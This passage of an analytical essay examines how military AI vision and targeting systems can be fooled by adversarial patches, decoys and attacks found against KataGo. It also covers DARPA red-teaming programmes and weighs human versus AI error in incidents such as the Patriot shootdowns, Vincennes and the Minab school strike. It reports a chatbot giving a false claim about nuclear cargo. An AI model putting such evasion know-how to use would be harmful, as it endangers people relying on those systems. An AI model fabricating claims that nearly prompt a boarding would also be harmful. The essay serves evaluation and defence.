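DARPA set up its GARD programme to develop defences against such attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme started from the view that existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and that common measures of robustness might have little to do with security. The programme produced public tools for testing defences, including a set of images of physical patches for research on object detectors.

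GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 financial year. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a DARPA official as saying that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise, and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. "State-of-the-art" compares these defences with others but doesn't show how often a determined opponent would get past them.

DARPA was much less confident when it started its next programme, SABER. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the Pentagon still has only a limited ability to test AI systems in the field for these weaknesses, and nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. It concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled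 the data and had access to the inner workings of the AI.

This counts against any claim that adversarial patches are already defeating weapons in war. It is weaker evidence that they never will, or that no one has tried. An army whose drone failed to detect a target might not know why, and an enemy with a working method would have good reason to keep it secret. Ordinary decoys and camouflage, which armies have used for much longer, are a separate matter because they can fool people too.

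SABER is meant to fill the gap with a red team, a group that plays the enemy. Over two years, the team is to attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones in realistic exercises. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract for the programme by February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), so the drone exercises may not have happened yet.

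### Raising the opponent's cost

A defence can be worth having even if someone can eventually beat it. One new attacker beat the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of training in 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when KataGo examined about 4,000. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo too expensive to exploit. That might be enough for an army facing a small armed group, since few such groups could afford the computing power, but a rival state could afford it.

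Using several sensors can also help, depending on how the system combines them. Suppose a disguise fools a camera 90% of the time and a thermal sensor 20% of the time, independently. If either sensor can raise the alarm, an attacker has to fool both to get through, which happens 18% of the time. But an enemy who wants to provoke a shooting at a harmless vehicle has to fool only one, which would work 92% of the time at the same success rates. If both sensors must detect a threat to raise the alarm, the attacker gets through 92% of the time and the provocation works 18% of the time. An army has to decide which error it fears more, as it did when it paired the AI with a guard.

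The SABER exercises should give some evidence on this. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors: colour cameras and laser ranging on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. The organisers will also vary how much the team knows about each system, which should show how much secrecy helps protect the systems.

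Secrecy probably helps against an opponent who must learn by trial and error. If one disguise in 100 worked, an attacker would need 100 attempts on average to find it, and the checkpoint would stop most of them. An opponent with a copy of the AI, perhaps from a captured weapon, could make all those attempts on a computer. An opponent without a copy may be able to use a similar public system instead. People beat FineArt, a closed Go program, with a strategy that researchers had discovered by attacking KataGo, a public one.

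The army can usually block an attack once it is known. In Go, Tseng and colleagues found that discovering new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. The opponent still has an advantage, because it can test a method privately and save it for a major assault. If a repair takes a week, every checkpoint that runs the same software stays exposed for that week.

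## How human observers are deceived, and what fools both

A paint pattern that fools the checkpoint AI would probably not fool a guard, but an attacker in a stolen ambulance might fool both. Armies have centuries of practice at deceiving people. They camouflage real targets, set out decoys and feed the enemy false reports. Deception also works better when an observer already expects to see a target or has little time to look.

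### Hidden tanks and decoys in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, partly to stop Serbian forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians. NATO pilots generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid ground fire. Serbian forces hid tanks under trees and in buildings, moved around in civilian cars and set out decoys.

How much NATO hit is still in dispute. *Disjointed War*, a RAND Corporation study, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by a former consultant to the US Air Force, collect the rival counts:

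| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

*Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 hits on other evidence. Nineteen reports were duplicates, nine strikes had hit decoys, and the investigators could not confirm the other 60. Known decoys account for 5% of the reports. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38%.

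NATO argued that the Serbs had towed most of the damaged vehicles away. *Disjointed War* casts doubt on this, because a team that visited almost all the reported strike sites found few wrecks and no drag marks. Yugoslavia also declared only nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999, though that figure is self-reported. The study attributes much of NATO's difficulty to cloud, rough terrain and good hiding places. Decoys may have contributed less to the Serbs' success than the popular story of duped pilots suggests, but nobody knows how many the Serbs set out, so the success rate per decoy can't be calculated.

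Hitting a decoy doesn't prove that it fooled the pilot either. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, recalls flying A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo, where pilots often bombed whatever they found without worrying much about whether it was real. If a commander would trade 20 bombs for one tank, it makes sense to attack anything with more than a one-in-20 chance of being a tank, as long as a mistake wastes only a bomb.

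### A barn full of sheep

Haun's worst mistake involved no decoy. On 11 May 1999, a drone saw Serbian vehicles moving into a large building, and other pilots attacked it. The next day Haun found a long metal barn in a village where intelligence had placed Serbian tanks. Heavy tracks led to the barn from nearby empty earth banks that looked like tank positions. The command centre approved a strike, and two Turkish aircraft joined him. The barn gave off the same yellowish-green smoke the other pilots had reported the day before, which seemed to confirm the target.

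Haun believed for more than a decade that he had destroyed Serbian armour. When he visited in 2010, the family told him the tanks had left the day before the attack. The barn had held 60 sheep, a tractor and a car, and the couple in the adjoining house had escaped into the woods.

Every sign Haun relied on was genuine but a day out of date. The command centre's approval was weak confirmation, because it rested on his description and the same expectation that tanks were hiding in barns. An enemy who understood that expectation could have made the tracks on purpose.

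### Wooden launchers in Ukraine

A Washington Post report, reprinted in the Press Herald, describes wooden replicas of advanced American rocket launchers in Ukraine. The replicas could look just like real artillery through a Russian drone's camera, and the drones sent the decoys' positions to ships carrying cruise missiles in the Black Sea. An anonymous Ukrainian official said the replicas had drawn at least ten missiles within a few weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent (2022).

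The steel company Metinvest makes other decoys. In a Wall Street Journal report posted on Metinvest's website, the head of its workshop says that about half of the 250 decoys it had supplied had been hit. Workers found that a smoke bomb inside a fake barrel could imitate the heat of a gun that had just fired.

Half is an impressive share, but the figure comes from the decoys' maker, without a matching figure for real howitzers in the same area. If Russian forces also hit half of those, the decoys were about as convincing as the guns. If they hit only a tenth, the decoys may have drawn more fire because they stood in the open.

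Outsiders often can't tell whether a decoy worked. Oman Daily Observer's *Russia claims to strike two Ukrainian Patriot systems* (2024) reports that in July 2024 Russia said it had struck two Patriot launchers near the Black Sea, while the commander of Ukraine's air force said the missiles had hit decoys. Both sides had a reason to make their claims, whether or not they were true.

A decoy can also succeed against a defender who suspects the truth. Russia sends decoy drones among armed ones, and Ukraine has to deal with the decoys too. According to ABC News' *Operation False Target*, one type carries a live camera that reveals the position of Ukraine's air defences. Better recognition, by a person or a machine, helps only if it is fast and reliable enough for the defender to risk holding fire.

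### Altered pictures that people see for a fraction of a second

A fair comparison gives people and machines the same inputs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) did this with photographs they had altered slightly to make ten image models mistake each one for something else, such as a cat for a dog. Each pixel changed by 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. People could notice the changes, but these did not generally affect what they saw when they had time to look.

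They then showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 thousandths of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short any further processing. Participants chose between two labels. There were four kinds of picture:

- an unaltered photograph
- a photograph with the change designed to mislead
- a photograph with the same change turned upside down, to test whether any added pattern would cause errors
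- a photograph of something else entirely, such as an aeroplane, altered to look more like one of the two options

When shown pictures of the aeroplane type, people chose the label the models had been steered towards more often than they would have by chance. They also made more errors on the misleading pictures than on those with the upside-down pattern.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect in what appears to be the same experiment. The misleading change raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down one, an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Two image models that were not used to design the changes were fooled far more often, in 57% to 89% of attacks.

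Elsayed and colleagues suggest that when people have more time to look, their brains use feedback between visual areas, and these models have no such feedback. They also suggest that people with unlimited time may have their own weaknesses, which attacks designed on these models don't exploit.

### Small shifts with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants saw two versions of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like a named object. In one version of the task, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

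People would have picked the version altered towards that object half the time if the changes had no influence. They picked it 3 to 5 percentage points more often than that in one experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. Even a change of two brightness steps had a reliable effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The omelette experiment also allows a direct comparison between people and a neural network that had played no part in designing the changes. At two brightness steps, people chose in the expected direction on 52% of trials, and the network did so on 85.3%. If the hidden change determined the choice on some trials and the rest were split evenly by chance, it would have determined 4% of people's choices (0.5 + 0.04/2 = 0.52) and about 71% of the network's.

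This is good evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns in images, but it doesn't show that they are equally easy to fool. People made few mistakes when they had to name the object in a single altered picture, even at 16 steps. The hidden change influenced their choice only when the visible content gave them no reason to prefer either picture. A guard deciding whether a lorry is a tank can rely on plenty of visible content.

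Time pressure matters less than the first experiment might suggest. When 50 people sorted cats from dogs with no time limit, at the larger change of 32 steps, they got 13.5% of the misleading pictures and 8.9% of the control pictures wrong. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may have occurred because the change covered up useful parts of the image.

Researchers also disagree about how much the overlap means. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably anticipate the labels machines gave to a wide range of fooling images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of that agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and found that the agreement fell almost to chance under tighter controls. Either way, anticipating a machine's mistake is different from making it, and being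 able to guess what will fool the AI makes a guard more useful.

### Newer models still see differently

Image models trained to resist small pixel changes might be expected to classify images more as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models with 1,008 generated images, each designed so that two of the models would confidently give different labels, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

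Each model matched an individual person's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other people matched it 85% to 87% of the time. The 50% figure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the two models in each comparison always disagreed. A person could side with only one of them, so the four models' scores had to average about 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one model matched people's choices much more often than the others, but none did.

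A fairer figure comes from 17 other models that had no part in generating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images have no true answer, so these figures don't measure accuracy. But the gap suggests that a human guard would add a different view even to an AI hardened against attack, and that a second guard would add less.

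Images can also be altered to fool people but not the model. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered small photographs until they looked like coloured noise, while the model still labelled them correctly with full confidence. A second network, used as a stand-in for a human viewer, recognised only 48.5% of them. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the model, but it was too small a study to measure the gap well. A person who overrode the model on images like these would usually be wrong.

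### A cardboard box and a wing full of tyres

Some tricks that fool machines are so crude that people find them funny. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a DARPA detector that engineers had trained on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two shuffled along under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. They apparently succeeded because the system had learned what a walking person looks like, and none of them looked like one.

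The story is plausible, but it rests on one DARPA official's recollection of an informal trial. The story includes no detection rate for ordinary days and no comparison with a human sentry. A human sentry might also ignore a still box, though probably not a moving one.

Satellite pictures from 2023 show car tyres spread over the wings of Russian bombers. A person can still recognise the bombers in these pictures, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. That supports the idea that the tyres could work, though Russia hasn't explained them, and there is no public record of a weapon missing a bomber because of them.

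Satellite pictures also show outlines of aircraft painted on Russian airfields. These are ordinary decoys that could mislead a hurried analyst as well as a machine. When the sun is low, the lack of shadows would reveal the decoys to both.

### Comparing the two kinds of deception

| | Deceiving people | Deceiving machines |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to devise | Low, but each decoy costs money to build | From almost nothing to a large computing bill, then cheap to copy |
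| Reuse | Often works on several people, who can still look again or ask | Can work on every copy of the system |
| Learning after exposure | Fast, if they find out | Fast for the exact trick, poor for variations |
| Detectability | A closer look or another sensor often exposes it | Often obvious to a person, while the machine stays confident |

A fake M777 howitzer costs less than $1,000, compared with several million dollars for a real one, according to a CNN report on Metinvest's website. A cardboard box costs even less. But a subtle attack on a strong system can be expensive to find. Tseng and colleagues needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor to train one new attacker to win 60% of its games against a hardened version of KataGo at a modest search setting. Such an attack makes sense for an enemy who plans to use it many times. If a pattern that fools an AI cost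 $50,000 to discover and $100 to paint each time, and each decoy cost $1,000, the pattern would be cheaper overall by the 56th use.

Participants in Reznik and colleagues' study mostly agreed with one another, so a picture that misleads one guard will probably mislead others. But guards at 1,000 checkpoints see the vehicle from different angles, and some will walk up to it or question the driver. Copies of an AI will do neither unless their designers provide for it.

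A commander can warn every guard about a trick in one sentence, and the guards can apply the warning to versions they have never seen. KataGo learned to stop the original ring attack but kept losing to variations of it. People can use their advantage only after they discover that someone has fooled them, which took Haun eleven years. Decoy makers exploit the delay. In a Financial Times report on Metinvest's website, the workshop's head says that a decoy that stands too long without drawing fire needs a new design, and that one redesign added more metal to the model howitzers.

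People can often notice something odd about a disguise meant for a machine, but the machine's confidence score may not help detect it. In Borji's tests, alarms based on confidence caught none of the altered images. An alarm that checked the model's internal features caught all of them, until Borji designed images to evade it too. People and machines are closer to equal at detecting decoys, because a good decoy looks like the real thing both on camera and to the eye. A thermal sensor might expose a decoy's cold wooden barrel, so Metinvest's workers heat theirs.

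On this evidence, machines seem much more vulnerable than people to tricks that exploit how they process an image. There is no comparable evidence that they are more vulnerable to realistic decoys, and a machine that compares data from several sensors could be better at spotting them than a tired analyst.

### When a guard makes the AI harder to fool

A guard helps most when a trick works on the AI but not on people, and the guard can see the vehicle. In the table below, which uses invented figures, a paint pattern fools the AI 90% of the time and the guard 5%, while a stolen ambulance fools each of them 60% of the time. Either can raise the alarm.

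| Chance that the attacker gets through | Paint pattern | Stolen ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 60% |
| Guard looks at the vehicle too | 4.5%, or 5% at worst | 36%, or 60% at worst |
| Guard sees only the AI's label | 90% | 60% |

The two figures in the middle row are for independent errors and for errors that overlap as much as possible. The guard may add no protection against the ambulance, because the features that fool the AI could also fool the guard.

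In the bottom row, even an alert guard makes no difference, because a screen that shows only "civilian vehicle, 98%" leaves out the details that would give the attacker away. The crews of the Russian missile ships were in a similar position, since coordinates from a drone can't show that a launcher is made of wood.

One of Haun's successful missions shows the value of checking a reported target independently. A radar aircraft had reported a convoy of 50 vehicles west of Pristina, but when Haun flew over it he saw a column of refugees. A drone then spotted armoured vehicles nearby, and he checked those himself too before firing. Villagers confirmed that target when he returned eleven years later.

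Showing a guard the AI's video feed as well as its label would partly help. The guard would probably notice a strange paint pattern or a walking box, but the guard and the AI would still depend on one camera, so anything that looks right at that distance and resolution could fool both. If there were also a second camera at another angle, or a soldier close enough to see into the vehicle, an attacker would have to fake what that camera or soldier sees too.

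## What military incidents show and do not show

Haun learned what had been in the barn only because he returned to Kosovo eleven years later. People rarely re-examine wartime decisions this way, and the decisions that become famous do not represent the rest well.

An incident usually becomes known because many people died or nearly died. Suppose human teams and AI-assisted teams each carry out 1,000 strikes and wrongly kill civilians in 20 of them. If reporters learn of 5 mistakes by the human teams and 15 by the AI-assisted teams, a count of known incidents would make AI look three times as dangerous. An army that concealed AI's role in its mistakes would bias the count the other way.

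Successes are even harder to count, because nothing happens when an operator rejects a bad target. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions a near miss that came to light. An American analyst consulted a chatbot, which falsely said that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts, and US forces nearly boarded the ship.

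An incident also does not show what a different decision-maker would have done, because nobody gave the same radar track to another crew or the same target list to analysts working without AI.

A single incident can still refute a general claim, such as the claim that a person at the controls will always stop a mistaken attack. Incidents can also show how a failure happens. The useful questions about each of the four cases below are who erred, whether others shared the fault, whether a person could have caught the error, and whether anyone did.

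### Two Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three airmen. Hawley describes both cases in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

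The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before a battery fired.

The F-18 was shot down under that new arrangement. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F-18.

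Both the machine and the people were at fault. The batteries used the same engagement logic, and their crews had learned to trust it. Hawley reports close calls in the 1991 Gulf War and similar incidents in later tests. An army board decided that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias, because the crews did what they were trained to do. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

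These cases are strong evidence that a crew can be present without being in control, but they don't provide a useful error rate. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but with so few engagements, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so there was about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, but many of those flights went nowhere near a Patriot.

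It is also unclear what the human alternative would have been. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an engagement. People could do so against ordinary aircraft, and Hawley's early studies had found automatic mode unsuitable for engaging them.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched nothing more in that campaign. The order was risky because a ballistic missile could have landed before permission came, but Hawley says that, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot at.

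### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the shift, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

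The machine made an error and a person caught it. The five warnings had a common cause, so an officer who treated each one as independent confirmation would have become more certain without good reason.

Petrov's decision, often the first example people give for keeping humans involved, is a single success. He later said he had been far from sure and that another officer might have reported an attack. Nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done with such a report. His reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack of five missiles.

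American officers similarly recognised false alarms in 1979 and 1980 after checking other sensors. By the method used for clean test records, three correct calls out of three are compatible with officers getting up to 63% of such alarms wrong. That figure assumes the three cases are a fair sample, which they may not be, because an error that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

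### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code.

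Here people misread data that were largely correct. US Navy investigators blamed stress and the expectation of an attack, the "scenario fulfilment" that Arkin cites. The display also contributed, because the large screens did not show altitude and operators had to compare successive figures on a smaller one to work out whether the aircraft was rising.

Several people in the same room made the same mistake, but the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, did not. He was following the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, but no rule required the two ships to agree, and he did not step in before the *Vincennes* fired.

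Of the four cases, this one supports Arkin most, but it does not show that a machine would have held fire. An automatic system would have had the correct altitude, yet the aircraft would still have been approaching the ship and not answering radio warnings.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) says that, if the reported toll is right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

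The death toll is disputed. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The senators' letter cites at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A separate UN communication mentioned at least 168 dead, so the figure of 168 children may actually be a count of all the dead.

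Within two weeks, a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). The school had once been part of a military base, and American databases still listed it as one. At that stage, officials attributed the strike to "human error in wartime" and said it was unlikely to be the result of new technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

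Later reports described a larger role for AI. Torpey summarises a September Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. It reported that staff had entered the site, along with other candidates, into Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, which listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the platform and expected it to flag outdated records. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

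CNN's sources, as The New Arab reports, say the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If both accounts are right, some people ignored these alerts while others trusted a check that did not exist. People left the record out of date, the software passed it on with a recommendation, and, as far as is known, people approved the strike, so "humans, not AI" seems too simple an explanation.

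Unlike a flaw in a model, the outdated record could mislead every person and program that used the database. A second analyst consulting the same database would not have caught the error, but other sources would have exposed it. The school had its own website, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

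US forces also had little time to recheck targets. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site beforehand.

Slower targeting without AI might have spared the school, but it can also go wrong. In 1999 American planners chose a building in Belgrade that turned out to be the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three people. The US government blamed faulty maps and databases, but China rejected that explanation.

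The inquiry's findings went to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The evidence about Maven's role therefore comes mainly from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to shift blame towards or away from the software.

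### Where the four cases differ

| | Who erred | Was the fault shared? | Could a person have caught it? | Did anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | The system, then its crews | Yes, through common software and training | Disputed | No |
| Petrov, 1983 | The satellite system | Yes, one cause produced all five warnings | Yes | Yes |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The crew | Within the ship | Yes | Another captain, who did not intervene |
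| Minab, 2026 | People and possibly the software's users | Yes, through the database | Yes | An analyst in 2019, whose note went astray |

Trust in the machine led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, although greater trust in the machine's data might have saved the airliner. Petrov, the captain of the *Sides* and the analyst in 2019 all had evidence or judgement that did not depend on whatever was misleading everyone else, but only Petrov was in a position to act on it. Human involvement may therefore help when someone has such independent evidence or judgement and can act on it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but four famous cases are too few to test it.

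### Somalia before and after Project Maven

A better test would compare many strikes that used AI with many that did not. The closest example is an analysis of US strikes in Somalia by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven platform, used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the programme's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, relying on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

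Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, which Airwars published with The Intercept. The deaths per strike below are calculated from these figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

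Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

Chance could explain the increase in the share of strikes that were harmful, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the true share had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

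The rules for strikes changed as well. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty before a strike. Lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes. Either change could have raised the toll per strike without any AI.

US forces had the looser rules for about nine months, from March to December, before they had Maven, so the timing could help separate the two causes. If one strike in five was already harming civilians during those months, the rules would be the more likely explanation. A rise only after December would point more towards Maven. The two-year totals can't be used to tell which happened, because they combine those nine months with the previous fifteen, when the rules were stricter.

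The tempo of strikes is harder to account for. The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting principles, which suggests that the rule change drove the increase. But Maven's purpose was to find more targets faster, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. If so, measuring only deaths per strike would leave out part of the harm Maven caused.

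During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Shabibi writes, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was about who was in it.

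Nobody outside the military knows which Somali strikes used Maven. If a quarter of them did, and the rest still harmed civilians 14% of the time, about 38% of the AI-assisted strikes would have had to harm civilians to raise the overall share to 20%. If fewer than a quarter used Maven, that percentage would have to be higher.

Even the death counts differ widely between sources. For the whole campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, while US forces confirm five. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, which is more than the low end of Airwars' estimate for nearly nineteen years. It probably includes reports that Airwars' campaign estimate leaves out.

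The Somali figures therefore can't show that Maven made strikes more dangerous. They don't support the claim that it made them safer either, although looser rules could have hidden an improvement. They also don't test the case where a machine is more accurate than people. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

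### The records a fair comparison needs

Some of the necessary records exist. In a report that Congress requires, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Investigators can sometimes check whether AI was used. Central Command told Airwars that an internal investigation of a February 2024 strike had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting.

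The public record for Somalia, though, is getting worse. US Africa Command counted at least 104 strikes there by late November 2026, but *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

A fair comparison would need a record of every candidate target, including those that people rejected, with these details:

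- what the AI recommended, how confident it was and which version of the software produced the answer
- what the analyst concluded before seeing that recommendation, and what the commander decided afterwards
- how old the intelligence was and which databases it came from
- the rules in force and the time available
- what investigators later found, ideally without knowing whether AI had taken part

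Even with perfect records, a comparison of strikes would be slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful strikes from 14% to 20%, at 95% confidence, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.06²

or about 600 strikes. At the 2026 pace in Somalia, 1,200 strikes would take more than ten years, and rare mass-casualty errors would take far longer. The groups would also have to face similar targets under similar rules. An army could arrange this by choosing at random which units received the AI first.

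A quicker method would be to have analysts and the AI judge the same target files separately while the existing process made the decisions. Each file would then test both, and nobody would be at additional risk. Investigators would also have to follow up a random sample of the rejected targets, because an army normally learns little about a building it decides not to bomb. The files could include some deliberately outdated records, such as a school still listed as a barracks, to measure how often analysts notice them with and without the AI's recommendation.

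## Decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes

An army with perfect records could know how often its guards and its AI fail, but it would still have to decide how much one disastrous month should count against a good average. To do that, it needs a decision rule, which turns the range of possible results into a single score for each option. Two armies with identical data can make opposite choices if they use different rules.

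The checkpoint example has four options:

| | Errors in an ordinary month (99%) | Errors in the month with the fault (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards alone | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| AI alone | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,490 |
| People review every AI decision | 2,380 | 21,000 | 2,566 |
| People stop the AI after three days of the fault | 1,000 | 7,700 | 1,067 |

The guards' total varies a little by chance, and the worst 1% of their months average about 3,150 errors.

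Leaving aside false alarms, the last option does at least as well as the AI alone and better than case-by-case review in both kinds of month, so any sensible rule will rank it above those two options. The guards are harder to rank.

### Expected loss and harm that grows faster than the count

Expected loss multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results:

E[L] = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

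Here L is the number of errors in a month, though a planner with a harm table could use harm instead. Bernoulli (1954, translated from a 1738 paper) reports in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* that mathematicians had agreed on this way of calculating since they first studied risk. *Risk*, a chapter of a decision theory course, gives the usual reason, which is that a good rule should consider every outcome and weight each in proportion to its probability.

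The AI alone scores 1,490 and the guards score 3,000, so the AI does much better under this rule. But the rule gives no extra weight to errors that all occur in one month.

Bernoulli's remedy was to replace amounts of money with their utility, meaning how much they are worth to the person who receives them. For losses, the equivalent is to let harm grow faster than the number of errors, for example as Lᵃ with a above 1. The AI's expected harm is then 0.99 × 1,000ᵃ + 0.01 × 50,000ᵃ and the guards' is 3,000ᵃ. Dividing both by 1,000ᵃ leaves

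0.99 + 0.01 × 50ᵃ for the AI, and 3ᵃ for the guards.

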